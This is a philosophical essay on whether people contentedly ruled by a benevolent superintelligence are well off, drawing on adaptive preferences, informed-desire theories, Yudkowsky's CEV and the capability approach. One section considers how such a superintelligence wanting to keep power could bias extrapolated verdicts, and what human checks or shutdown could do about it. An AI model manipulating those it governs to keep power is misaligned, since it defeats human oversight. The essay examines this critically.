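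Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), goes further and argues that adapting is often wise. He distinguishes several changes that other writers treat as one. A woman who has learned that nothing she does will help may stop acting on her desires or come to believe that they don't matter, but she still has them and is unhappy. The fox who decides the grapes are sour has acquired a false belief about them. Other people work themselves into disgust at what they cannot have while still secretly wanting it. Breakey contrasts all of these with what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person stops wanting something because wanting it was not making her happy.

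The name comes from the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought happiness depends largely on wanting what one can get. Breakey says hopeless desires cause people anxiety before they fail and disappointment afterwards. The wanting can itself be unpleasant, like an itch, and it competes with other desires that could be satisfied. He does not think people have to change their desires as deliberately as a Stoic in training. Someone who burns her old love letters and makes herself leave the house is also taking control of what she wants.

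Breakey says Vasanti was resigned to the abuse but had not adapted to it, since she hated it throughout. Nussbaum partly agrees, describing Vasanti's adaptation as the shallowest of her examples. The women in Andhra Pradesh are harder for Breakey to explain this way, because they do not seem to have hated their conditions before the programme. They lacked information about their health, and he accepts that adaptation based on mistakes may not survive reflection.

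The Stoics also thought that wanting less could make a person free. Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so a free person wants nothing that depends on others. Breakey agrees that adapting can keep other people from having power over us, and this is true of some kinds of power. If a ward does not care about sailing, the superintelligence cannot control her by threatening to take away her boat. But it can still take the boat and make the laws she lives under, which is the power that concerned Berlin and Pettit. Epictetus's advice is more useful to someone who cannot escape a master than to someone deciding whether to accept one.

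Breakey himself limits what adaptation can justify. A woman in an illiberal society may reasonably stop wanting a career, and others should respect her choice. But her choice doesn't show that a career would be bad for her daughter, who may have different opportunities. If she thinks it would, she is reasoning like the fox. Similarly, a first-generation ward may be wise to stop missing elections, but this gives her no reason to think that her children are better off without them.

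### Wards who lack only control

The classic cases all involve people who lack something that nearly everyone agrees is good, such as food, safety or fair pay. That lack is how we can tell that their judgement has gone wrong. If a malnourished woman says she is well, a doctor can weigh her and test her blood. The wards, by contrast, are healthy, rich and safe. They lack only control over how they are ruled, and the two sides disagree about whether people need that.

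This greatly limits what the theory of adaptive preferences can show on its own. Suppose a critic says that a born ward's contentment is deformed because she has learned to do without self-government. The critic is assuming that self-government is worth having. If it isn't, the ward is like the child who stopped wanting to fly. The theory gives us a reason not to treat her contentment as proof that she is missing nothing. To show that she is missing something, the critic needs a separate argument, such as Nussbaum's claim that people have a right to certain capabilities, or real opportunities, whether or not they want them. Breakey suggests that people may need some control, because those who are powerless in nearly everything seem to become helpless and unhappy instead of adapting. But the wards run their own private lives, and that might be enough.

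In the classic cases, someone also profits. Hugh Auld got Douglass's wages, and Jayamma's husband got a housekeeper and kept his own wages. Douglass later wrote that slaveholders allowed holidays, when men could visit their wives and win glory at wrestling, because these pleasures kept slaves from thinking about freedom and made a revolt less likely. The wards have tournaments too, but the superintelligence holds them because people enjoy them, and it may gain nothing from the wards.

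A carer who takes nothing from its wards commits no theft or exploitation, so much of what was wrong with slavery is absent, and our horror at Auld should not carry over to it. However, such a carer may still influence what people want. Auld wanted contented slaves because they were less trouble, and a benevolent superintelligence has at least as strong a motive to make its wards content, because their happiness is its whole purpose.

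The nearest historical parallel may be a prosperous wife in Mill's time, with servants, good health and a husband who adored her. She had little legal control over her life, and she may have been very happy. Most people now think the law wronged her anyway, which suggests that an arrangement can wrong someone who is not deprived in the ordinary sense. But her husband benefited from the arrangement and had rights she lacked, whereas no human in the ward society has more say than any other. If Victorian marriage was wrong because it put women beneath men, the parallel is weaker than it looks, unless being beneath a superintelligence is just as bad.

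### Loss, upbringing and design

Wards could become content in at least three ways. They might adapt after losing self-government or grow up without it, or the superintelligence might design them to be content. The arguments above do not apply equally to all three.

Elster's account fits first-generation wards who have lost something they used to want. Breakey's defence helps the same people most, since they can know what they are giving up and why it would be pointless to go on wanting it. A ward's satisfaction score would be the same whether she had wisely stopped wanting elections or had fooled herself into believing they were never any good.

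Sen's account fits people born as wards, because it includes lifelong habit. Mill's complaint that people cannot judge between two systems when they have known only one also applies to them. Elster's account does not fit them, because they never tried to get the independence they lack. Nussbaum also reports the legal theorist Cass Sunstein's argument that, because laws and institutions shape what people want, defenders of an institution cannot justify it merely by pointing out that people want it. If the superintelligence's schools teach children that its rule is natural, it is no surprise when they grow up to approve of it.

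But upbringing also shapes the preferences of people in democracies, who learn at school that voting is important and mostly grow up to agree. If upbringing were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to ignore the democrat's preference as well as the ward's. Mill's partial answer is to let people try the alternatives and see what they choose. Citizens of a democracy can, at least in principle, correct what they learned as children this way, and they sometimes vote to give some of their power to experts. Born wards cannot do the same because they have no vote to take power back.

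The superintelligence might instead design its wards' preferences deliberately, by choosing embryos that will grow into placid adults or adjusting people's brains so that the question of who rules never interests them. Elster's theory helps little here, because he distinguishes manipulation from adaptation. Mill's account of girls' education comes closer, since he thought men were shaping women's characters to suit themselves. Berlin's argument applies most directly, because he holds that a tyrant does not free people by removing the desires he has decided not to satisfy. Baber's defence of preference theories, by contrast, leaves very little to object to. If designed wards would turn down self-government even when they fully understood it and could have it, they are getting what they prefer. A preference theorist who finds this disturbing has to say that the origin of a preference matters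 too.

Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now an adult, free of them, and she loves the game. Her parents treated her badly, but it would be cruel to take away her racket. Designed wards might be in the same position. If they love their lives, we would have a strong reason not to force elections on them, but still no reason to think the superintelligence was right to make them that way.

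## Judging by what people would want if fully informed

A welfarist can admit that people may be contented for bad reasons, such as ignorance or a one-sided education, and still hold that only welfare matters. She can count the wards' idealized preferences, meaning what they would want, or want for their actual selves, if they were fully informed and reasoning well, rather than what they actually want. On this view, wardship is good for the wards if they would still choose it once they knew everything relevant to the choice, and the survey average of 9 does not by itself show that they would. Bentham's Bulldog similarly says that people have reason to pursue what they would want if they were wiser.

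A welfarist can make this change without giving up welfarism. *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner 1992) divides the classical utilitarians' view into three claims: only welfare is desirable as an end, welfare is happiness, and happiness is pleasure. Sumner suggests that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick cared most about the first. A welfarist can keep that claim and replace the other two.

### From what people want to what they would want

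A woman who drinks arsenic because she thinks it is water would not want the drink if she knew what was in it. Several philosophers have based theories of what is good for a person on cases like hers.

In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly calling the relevant facts to mind. A desire that rests on a mistake should fade under this treatment. John Harsanyi's 1982 version leaves out the therapy and describes only the end state. The forum writer crazy88 and a co-author quote his definition: a person's rational wants are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing.

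These versions have trouble with people who need information. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not bother, because she would already know. Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids this problem by defining a person's good as what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. The informed self knows everything about the actual person and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning, but she is advising someone who is still ignorant.

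Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton calls such things a person's objective interests because they depend on natural facts and not on anyone's opinion. So everyone in the ward society, including the wards themselves, could be wrong about what is good for the wards.

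Wayne Sumner's theory is closer to the survey. According to the summary of his *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (1996), welfare is the only basic ethical value and is closely connected with happiness or life satisfaction. But he counts happiness as welfare only when it is authentic, meaning that the person is informed and autonomous. If a woman has been happy with a partner who deceived her for years, she may decide when she finds out that those years went badly, or that they were good anyway, and Sumner leaves that judgment to her. To be autonomous, she must also judge her life by her own standards, not ones produced by brainwashing or indoctrination.

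### Testing a ward

Take Ines, a born ward of forty who teaches the cello, sits on the town council and rates her life 9. Railton's test has four steps:

1. Describe Ines as she is, including her temperament, her friendships and her abilities.
2. Imagine a second Ines who knows all this and everything relevant about both ways of living.
3. Remove any errors from the second Ines's reasoning.
4. Find out what the second Ines would want the first to want.

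The second step requires a great deal of information. The informed Ines must know how the superintelligence makes its rules and what it would do if people disobeyed them. She must know how well ten million people would govern themselves, including how many would die because they made worse decisions than the superintelligence. She must also know what self-government would be like for Ines in particular, who might love campaigning or dread every meeting.

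In the fourth step, the informed Ines considers Ines's present situation, in which nobody can remove the superintelligence. She might therefore want Ines not to care about elections, for the same reason that Breakey thinks it wise to give up hopeless desires. That could be excellent advice for a ward, but it would not show that Ines is better off as a ward than as a citizen. To learn that, we have to ask which arrangement the informed Ines would want her to live under if both were available.

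Sumner's test requires less knowledge, since Ines does not need to know what it is like to be a senator. She believes that her council chooses the date of the harvest festival, but the superintelligence chooses it. Her mistake takes nothing away from her welfare if she would laugh on finding out, but her rating of 9 is too high if she would feel that her years on the council had been a sham.

The condition of autonomy is harder to check. It is procedural, meaning that it concerns how Ines acquired her standards, whatever they are. We would need to know whether her teachers presented self-government fairly, and whether she could have come to value it without anyone steering her away. First-generation wards formed their standards before the superintelligence took over, although it may have influenced them since. Wards whom it designed to be placid seem to fail the condition. If Ines fails it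 too, her satisfaction is not reliable evidence that her life is going well, but that does not show that her life is going badly.

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. The danger is clear in the case of a ward who takes no interest in who rules her or why. If information matters only when it would change how she feels about her life, almost nothing about the superintelligence will matter. A subjectivist may be happy to accept this, since the life is the ward's own. But a critic who hoped that requiring her to be informed would expose a bad arrangement will be disappointed.

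### Whether one person can compare the lives

In a 1994 article, David Sobel doubted that anyone could be the informed judge these theories need. He argued that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as it would have been without the first. Ines, for example, has never had a vote, and a woman who still remembers thirty years as a citizen cannot find out what that is like.

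Sobel thought amnesia was the most promising solution. The judge would live each life in turn, forget it, and get all her memories back at the end. But she would then look back from a point of view that belonged to none of the lives, and might misjudge what each had been like from the inside. The process might also drive her mad. There would also be more than one judge, since a person's outlook changes with age, and an informed Ines of twenty might disagree with an informed Ines of sixty. Finally, a judge who had become so much wiser might see the actual Ines as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual Ines would be better off dead.

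Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's informed self may be a stranger to her. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same name, describes a person who upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. But if the actual person has none, she may not care what this empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying idea that we should not judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own.

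Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. To fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, a person would have to change so much between them that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

In 1988, David Velleman made a different complaint about Brandt. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly, but there are many vivid ways to present the same facts, and they can move people differently. Ines might want one thing after reading an accurate table of deaths under bad governments and another after watching an accurate film about one family, and it is hard to say which is the right way to inform her.

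### Two orders and two verdicts

The order of the information can also matter. Suppose the informed Ines learns about wardship and self-government by imagining a life under each, and remembers the first when she starts the second. Suppose also that only two things matter to her. Wardship is 4 points better for safety and ease, and self-government is 3 points better for having a say. Like most people, she feels losses more strongly than gains, and she counts a loss double.

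| Order | Change in safety and ease | Change in having a say | Total for the second life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardship, then self-government | loses 4, felt as −8 | gains 3 | −5 | Wardship |
| Self-government, then wardship | gains 4 | loses 3, felt as −6 | −2 | Self-government |

Ines ends up with the same facts either way, but she prefers whichever life came first. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses the opposite pattern, in which someone who marries will prefer being single and someone who stays single will prefer being married. In both cases, the person's preferences give no stable standard for comparing the two lives.

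A defender of idealization can say that counting losses double is a mistake good reasoning would remove. A comment on crazy88's post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives a similar answer to Sobel's worry about the judge who thinks her actual self would be better off dead. The commenter notes that people usually feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains, that this already makes their choices inconsistent, and that any idealization must therefore replace this uneven weighting with a consistent valuation of outcomes. If Ines counts losses and gains equally, wardship scores higher, 4 to 3, in either order.

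That repair works only if the values of 4 and 3 stay fixed. Suppose Ines gets a clinic built during her imagined years as a citizen, and comes to value having a say at 6 points instead of 3. She would then prefer self-government, by 6 points to 4. If she had lived as a ward first, she might have kept the lower value, because having a say would have seemed to her like a lot of tedious meetings. Neither valuation contains an obvious error, and we can't determine which belongs to the real Ines by learning more facts.

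### What survives the objections

Several replies to Sobel and Rosati lower the standard for the judge. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, thinks Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. He cites two theses from 2006. In one, Stephen Campbell argues that a rough ranking of lives is good enough, as it is for flavours of ice cream. In the other, Anton Tupa argues that knowing facts about a life can be enough to judge it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Norlin suggests that theories could ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If Ines already wishes she were more empathetic, an empathetic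 adviser is less of a stranger to her.

These replies are convincing for the easy cases. We do not need a perfect judge to know that Lonnie should drink water, or that Nussbaum's malnourished women would want clean water once they knew what dirty water was doing to them. Wardship is harder because life as a ward and life outside wardship each shape the values people use to judge them.

Another response is to keep all the judges and combine their opinions. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, thinks of himself as a collective of selves with different values when he faces a choice that will change him, such as whether to adopt a child. crazy88 and the co-author describe a parliament in which informed versions of one person vote and trade with each other. They think this escapes most of Sobel's objections, at least if the aim is to find good evidence of what someone values rather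 than to define it. But they admit that somebody may have to choose the members carefully. A parliament mostly of versions of Ines who grew up as citizens would probably vote differently from one full of lifelong wards.

A reader of Gwern's post suggests that if the informed versions go on disagreeing, the lives may be incomparable. This is a reasonable conclusion. It leaves the contentment reply without its evidence that wardship is as good for Ines as self-government, and it means the critic cannot use her welfare to show that wardship is worse.

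One could also rely more on Ines's present values. The commenter who discussed losses and gains knows that heroin addiction would make him want heroin, but he does not think this gives anyone a reason to supply it, because he judges addiction by the values he has now. By this standard, a first-generation ward who values self-government could reject a future in which she has learned to love being a ward. But Ines learned her present values in the superintelligence's schools, and that schooling is what made her contentment suspect. Idealization that stays close to those values may preserve the effects of her upbringing, while idealization that moves far from them gives her Rosati's reason to ignore the result.

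Another question is why the informed self's choice matters at all. The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises it as a version of the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*: is something good for me because my ideal self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is good for me? David Enoch, in a passage that a commenter on Gwern's post quotes, compares idealizing a person to putting fresh batteries in a watch. We change the batteries because the watch is supposed to match a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would not have that reason to change them.

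If the informed Ines would choose self-government because she sees that it is good for people, then its goodness explains her choice, and the welfarist has accepted something like an objective list. If instead her choice is what makes self-government good, the welfarist must explain why this choice counts and not the one she would have made had she learned things in a different order.

### The carer as examiner

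Nobody in the ward society could carry out these tests without help, because predicting what Ines would want after absorbing all the facts requires a detailed model of her mind and a good forecast of how a self-governing society would turn out. Only the superintelligence has these, so the wards would have to ask it whether they would approve of its rule if they were fully informed.

The best-known proposal for having a machine do this is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, since he would ask for box B if he knew. Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish Fred's volition. He proposes that a superintelligence work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.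 It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree, and leave people's options open where it cannot predict what they would decide.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become doubtful. "Spread" means that the person's volition is unpredictable, and "muddle" means that it is self-contradictory. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, so the distance in his case is short, but at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

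In this scheme, the strength and clarity of people's wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In the ward society, one million people with a firm and considered wish to govern themselves might likewise counter six million who vaguely liked being looked after. If the wards' extrapolated wishes diverged about who should rule, the superintelligence would have to leave that question open, which it can hardly do while nobody can remove it.

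Yudkowsky does not defend wardship. He says the future of humankind is lost in a scenario like the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. He hopes that people will take over by direct vote once they are wise enough, but until then they depend on the machine's account of what they would want.

A superintelligence that wanted to stay in power could get a favourable verdict without lying. It would only have to take Ines through wardship first and report the result. It could also choose that order innocently, because it seemed the natural way to teach someone who had grown up as a ward. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, repeats an argument that designers cannot leave it to the machine to choose whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them.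 Moret is mainly worried about animals and digital minds, but the choice of whose views to include is just as important here, because a superintelligence that selects the embryos for the next generation selects many of the people whose wishes it will later extrapolate.

Yudkowsky thinks humans should be very careful about predicting what someone else would want if fully informed. If a person has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks others should accept that answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following that person's volition while the person protests. His reasons are that people are bad at such predictions and that evolution has made them too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". A superintelligence might have neither fault, but its wards would need to know that before they could rely on its verdict, and they could not learn it from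 the verdict itself.

The circularity is less troubling if the verdict goes against the superintelligence. If it said that its wards would dismiss it if they were fully informed, they would have good reason to believe this, because it is hard to see why a superintelligence would invent it. A favourable verdict is much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence that was dishonest or sincerely mistaken could be expected to give the same verdict as an honest one whose wards would approve.

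### Whether independent checks would help

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, imagines this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to get an outcome they liked better. It also warns that coherent extrapolated volition is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence.

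A human judge would offer some protection against an obvious disaster, but would be less useful for deciding whether wardship is good for people. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks look at the future their machine has planned and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that would shock us, as the America of 2000 would have shocked Americans of 1800. A judge who recoiled from the ward society might be right, or she might be mistaken, as the Greeks were. She would also see only what the machine showed her.

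Arbital describes a further check, in which the machine would separately extrapolate the volitions of the people who contributed to the project, and approve or reject the result for everyone according to them. This might protect the contributors from a selfish majority, but the check would still depend on the machine's own extrapolation.

A better check would compare the machine's predictions with what real people come to think. A human committee could choose a thousand wards at random and teach them about self-government for a year, with half taught the material in one order and half in the other. The superintelligence would first record its prediction of what each ward would conclude. If its predictions were accurate and the order made little difference, people would have some reason to trust its simpler extrapolations. This follows Yudkowsky's own rule that people should not trust anything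 until they see that it works better than they do.

The experiment could not test what Ines would want after changes that no human can undergo. The superintelligence could also make its predictions come true by influencing the wards during the year, so the committee would need schools and computers that the superintelligence could not influence. A second AI, built by other people, could repeat the extrapolation as a check. But the wards would have these safeguards only as long as the superintelligence allowed it. Yudkowsky also suggests that people would be worse off if the machine argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. Withholding that reasoning would make the predictions even harder to check.

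Checks would be most useful before anyone handed over power. Yudkowsky allows the programmers to stop the machine, though not to steer it, until they set it irrevocably in motion. People who could still refuse, and who had tested the predictions with equipment they controlled, might have good evidence that wardship would suit them. Their approval would be much weaker evidence that it would suit Ines, who was not yet born. Her generation would have the same protection only if somebody could still switch the superintelligence off, and anyone who could do that would not be its ward.

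## Judging by what people are able to do and be

The tests in which an informed Ines judges her own life all begin with what she wants, whereas Amartya Sen begins with what she can do. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied with his lot. Sen thinks nobody can believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy.

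Amartya Sen accepts that happiness is one of the things that make a life good, but he denies that it is the only one or that it can measure the others. People can say without contradiction that they still value something but have learned to be happy without it. A first-generation ward might say this about elections while rating her life 9 out of 10. Desire is no better a measure, because people without hope stop wanting what they cannot get.

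Sen also rejects wealth as a measure of the standard of living. If the richer of two poor men eats more but is worse nourished because of a parasitic disease, the other man has the higher standard of living. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, makes the same point about countries. In 1984 South Africa's income per head was about seven times that of Sri Lanka or China, yet its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China.

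### Fasting and starving

A person's functionings, in Sen's terms, are the things she does and is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Her capability is the set of combinations of functionings that she has a real opportunity to choose. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference with Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. Gandhi was no better nourished than a starving famine victim, but he could have eaten, so he had a capability that the victim lacked.

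A citizen who never votes because she finds politics dull may spend her days exactly as a ward does, but only the citizen could vote if she wanted to. A welfarist will ask what the ability to vote is worth to a ward who would never use it.

Sen points out that in standard economic theory, a consumer who loses every option except the one she was going to choose is exactly as well off as before. By this measure, a superintelligence that could predict Ines's choices could remove all her other options without harming her. If it knew she would play the cello every evening, for example, it could remove every other instrument from the city.

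Sen thinks having a choice can be valuable in itself. A welfarist may call this a bare assertion, but Gandhi's case suggests an argument for it. He could not have fasted if nobody had been willing to give him food, because fasting means turning food down. Similarly, a citizen who leaves politics to her neighbours trusts them with a power she shares. A ward cannot do this with the superintelligence, because she has no power to hand over. She is therefore missing something, though many wards might not think it matters much.

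### Well-being, agency and process

A person can have goals other than her own good. Someone who dies for a cause may achieve what she most wanted, though it does her no good. Sen calls this an achievement of agency, as distinct from well-being. His *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* treats the two as different perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. A ward who wants future generations to make their own laws might therefore have an excellent life but be unable to do anything about what she cares about most. A survey of her life satisfaction could easily miss this.

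Sen also cares about how things come about. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she loses the evening she wanted. If they order her to go out, she gets it, but they have still forced her. Sen says that both orders violate the process aspect of her freedom, and that the first also takes away an opportunity. In other work he contrasts a "culmination outcome", the end result alone, with a "comprehensive outcome", which includes the process that led to it. If the wards choose 1 October for their harvest festival, the culmination outcome is the same as if the superintelligence chooses that date for them, but the comprehensive outcome is different.

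Dold and Lewis (2023) follow Sen and argue in *neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* that people care about the process because they value a sense of agency. That would give welfarists a reason to care about the process too, but only when people notice it. Ines already has a sense of agency because she wrongly believes that her council chooses the date.

Sen admits that capabilities cannot fully account for whether a process is fair. Women tend to live longer than men who get the same care, so a government that aimed only to equalize the capability to live long might give men more medical attention. He thinks this would be unfair to women. Similarly, a superintelligence could give people excellent opportunities while treating them unfairly.

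### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen has never drawn up a definitive list of capabilities. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) lists ten that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires. Each has a threshold, which nations may set somewhat differently, and in her view a society is not even minimally just until every citizen is above all ten. Having a great deal of one capability does not make up for lacking another.

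She distinguishes internal capabilities, the abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that let the person use them. Someone who has learned to think critically about the government but is not allowed to speak about it has only the internal capability. The thresholds apply to combined capabilities.

| Capability | What it includes | The ward society |
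|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to the end of a life of normal length | High |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | High |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from violence, choice about sex and reproduction | High, unless the superintelligence selects embryos |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, religion, pleasure | High, if schools teach fairly about self-government |
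| Emotions | Love, grief, gratitude, justified anger | High |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of what is good and planning one's life | Doubtful |
| Affiliation | Friendship and concern for others, and treatment as an equal | High among humans |
| Other species | Living in relation to animals and nature | Probably high |
| Play | Laughter, games and recreation | High |
| Control over one's environment | Effective political participation, and property and work on equal terms | Fails on politics, probably high on property and work |

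It is doubtful that the wards have practical reason, because they plan their private lives but not the rules they live under. Nussbaum says that people who are well fed but have no power to plan for their own health and nutrition are being looked after like infants. The wards do better than this, since they can choose what to eat and how to spend their time. A defender could add that people have always planned around things they cannot change, such as the weather, but the superintelligence chooses its rules for reasons it could explain. The wards would score higher if it explained them honestly. As things are, Ines has planned part of her life around her mistake about the council.

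The wards lack political control by definition, since they cannot dismiss the superintelligence. Letting councils decide some matters, such as the date of a festival, would be an improvement, but elections that the superintelligence could overrule at will would not be enough. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum notes that women in many nations have a nominal right to take part in politics but lack the capability, because they may face violence if they leave home.

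So under Nussbaum's theory, the ward society is unjust, however healthy and playful its people are. Sen's method is less decisive. He says that one life is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. The ward society has better health than any present democracy but less political control, so this rule does not rank them. To rank them, people have to decide how much each thing counts, though Sen thinks a rough range may be enough. Suppose the ward society scores 9 out of 10 for health and 1 for political control, and a democracy scores 7 for each. The wards are 2 points ahead on health and 6 behind on control, so they do better overall only if a point of health counts more than three times as much as a point of control. Two people who disagree about whether health counts as much as control or twice as much can still agree that the democracy is better.

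Nussbaum also considers cases in which people cannot have every capability. Some poor parents in India kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. She calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs someone, even if one is clearly better. The state of Kerala made it possible for these children to attend school by offering flexible hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages. If people could get the wards' medicine only by accepting a ruler they could not dismiss, Nussbaum would presumably call that choice tragic too. She would want them to look for a way to get the medicine without giving up that power, such as having doctors consult a superintelligence that people can switch off.

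### Whether political control belongs on the list

A defender of wardship can reply that the wards fail only because Nussbaum put political control on the list. Nussbaum agrees that each item needs an argument. For play, she points out that women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework have little time for friends or politics. She also says play is itself part of a worthwhile life.

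A common argument for the vote is that rulers neglect people without it, but this superintelligence does not neglect anyone. Nussbaum also argues that unequal voting rights are an insult, as they would be if women had half as many votes as men. But none of the wards has a vote, so they are equal in this respect, and her argument has the same limit as the comparison with Victorian wives.

She is more convincing when she says that nearly everyone who uses the approach would ban slavery, even if a majority wanted it and the slaves had agreed to it by contract. This shows that contentment and consent cannot justify every arrangement. But nobody owns the wards or profits from their work, so we need a further argument to show that contentment and consent cannot justify wardship.

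Nussbaum does let surrogates act for some people. If a person with a severe cognitive disability cannot choose for herself, someone else may vote on her behalf. This does not justify treating the superintelligence as a surrogate for everyone, even though it makes much better political choices than any human. Nussbaum allows a surrogate because the person cannot develop enough ability to choose, and the wards can. They can still choose when the superintelligence chooses better, just as people can still play chess when a champion plays better.

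### Capabilities held at the carer's pleasure

The wards' high scores depend on what the superintelligence continues to allow. Nussbaum borrows the idea of "capability security" from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who argue that people must be able to count on having a capability in the future. Vasanti could work and look after her health while she depended on a loan from her brothers, but they could demand the money or turn her out of the house at any time. A later loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association was secure as long as she worked regularly and made the payments. Nussbaum argues that a government that bewitches people into feeling secure has not given them capability security. The wards' confidence in the superintelligence would therefore not prove that they have it.

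The brothers' loan was a problem because they might well have withdrawn it and Vasanti could not have stopped them. The wards could not stop a superintelligence from withdrawing its care either, but if it is reliably kind, it is less likely to take away their medicine than a parliament is to cut a health budget. People can, however, take a government to court or vote against it. Nussbaum says that nations often protect capabilities with a constitution that is hard to amend, but that this works only if people have access to courts and good reason to trust the judges. If the superintelligence ran the courts, a constitution would give the wards little protection beyond its goodwill.

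A ward who can sail today, and will be able to sail whenever she likes for the rest of her life, seems to have a real opportunity to sail. But she has no protection if the superintelligence is less kind than she thinks. The example assumes that it is kind, whereas real wards would have to find out. They would also take a larger risk than Vasanti took with her brothers, because one change in the superintelligence could take away all their capabilities at once. Even people who do not enjoy politics therefore have a reason to value political control, since it helps them protect their other capabilities.

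### Whether the approach lets experts overrule people

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen's emphasis on freedom misses benefits people receive without exercising any freedom. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* defends Sen against this criticism. The ward society provides many benefits of the kind Cohen describes. If the superintelligence removes cholera from the water, everyone gains, including people who never think about it. But Sen counts avoiding disease among the things people should be able to do, and Nussbaum says capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them, so both can count the clean water as a benefit.

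The economist Robert Sugden worries more about liberty. He agrees with Mill that people should be free to act on their own desires, whatever they are. Sen instead refers to what people have reason to desire, which he expects democratic discussion to help settle. Sugden fears that society, or a few theorists, will decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly, and he cites Nussbaum's work as evidence. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* replies that his objection succeeds only against a narrow reading of Sen, one that Sen himself criticizes for leaving too little room for liberty. It adds that Nussbaum, like Mill, would let people act on any desire that does not harm others.

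Sen himself replies that paternalism means rejecting a person's own evaluation of her life, which may differ from how happy she is. If a ward says that she is happy but that her life lacks something important, judging her life by happiness alone rejects her evaluation.

Nussbaum's main protection against paternalism is that people may turn down what a capability offers. Someone with enough food can fast, and someone with a vote can stay at home. This protects people less well when the capability is political. Suppose four million wards want to govern themselves and six million want to leave everything to the superintelligence. If all ten million get the power to dismiss it, the six million must live with the result even if they refuse to vote. Their neighbours may eventually win a majority and make worse laws. Anyone who insists on giving people this power is overruling the six million, so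 Sugden's worry applies here to some extent. But it hardly supports rule by the superintelligence, which could impose its own view of what is best for people more easily than any theorist could.

### Who writes the list

Nussbaum argues that without a definite list of capabilities, Sen's approach offers only an outline of what a just society should provide. Sen is willing to discuss particular capabilities, including participation in public life. He objects to a fixed list that theorists write without public discussion, because he thinks people should be able to decide what goes on it and to change their minds.

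Baujard and Gilardone (2015) go further in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, arguing that merely replacing welfare with capabilities and adding those up would keep the structure of welfarism. On their reading of Sen, the people whose lives are being judged must help decide what counts and how much. If so, ten high scores would not show that the ward society is good unless the wards had helped choose what to score.

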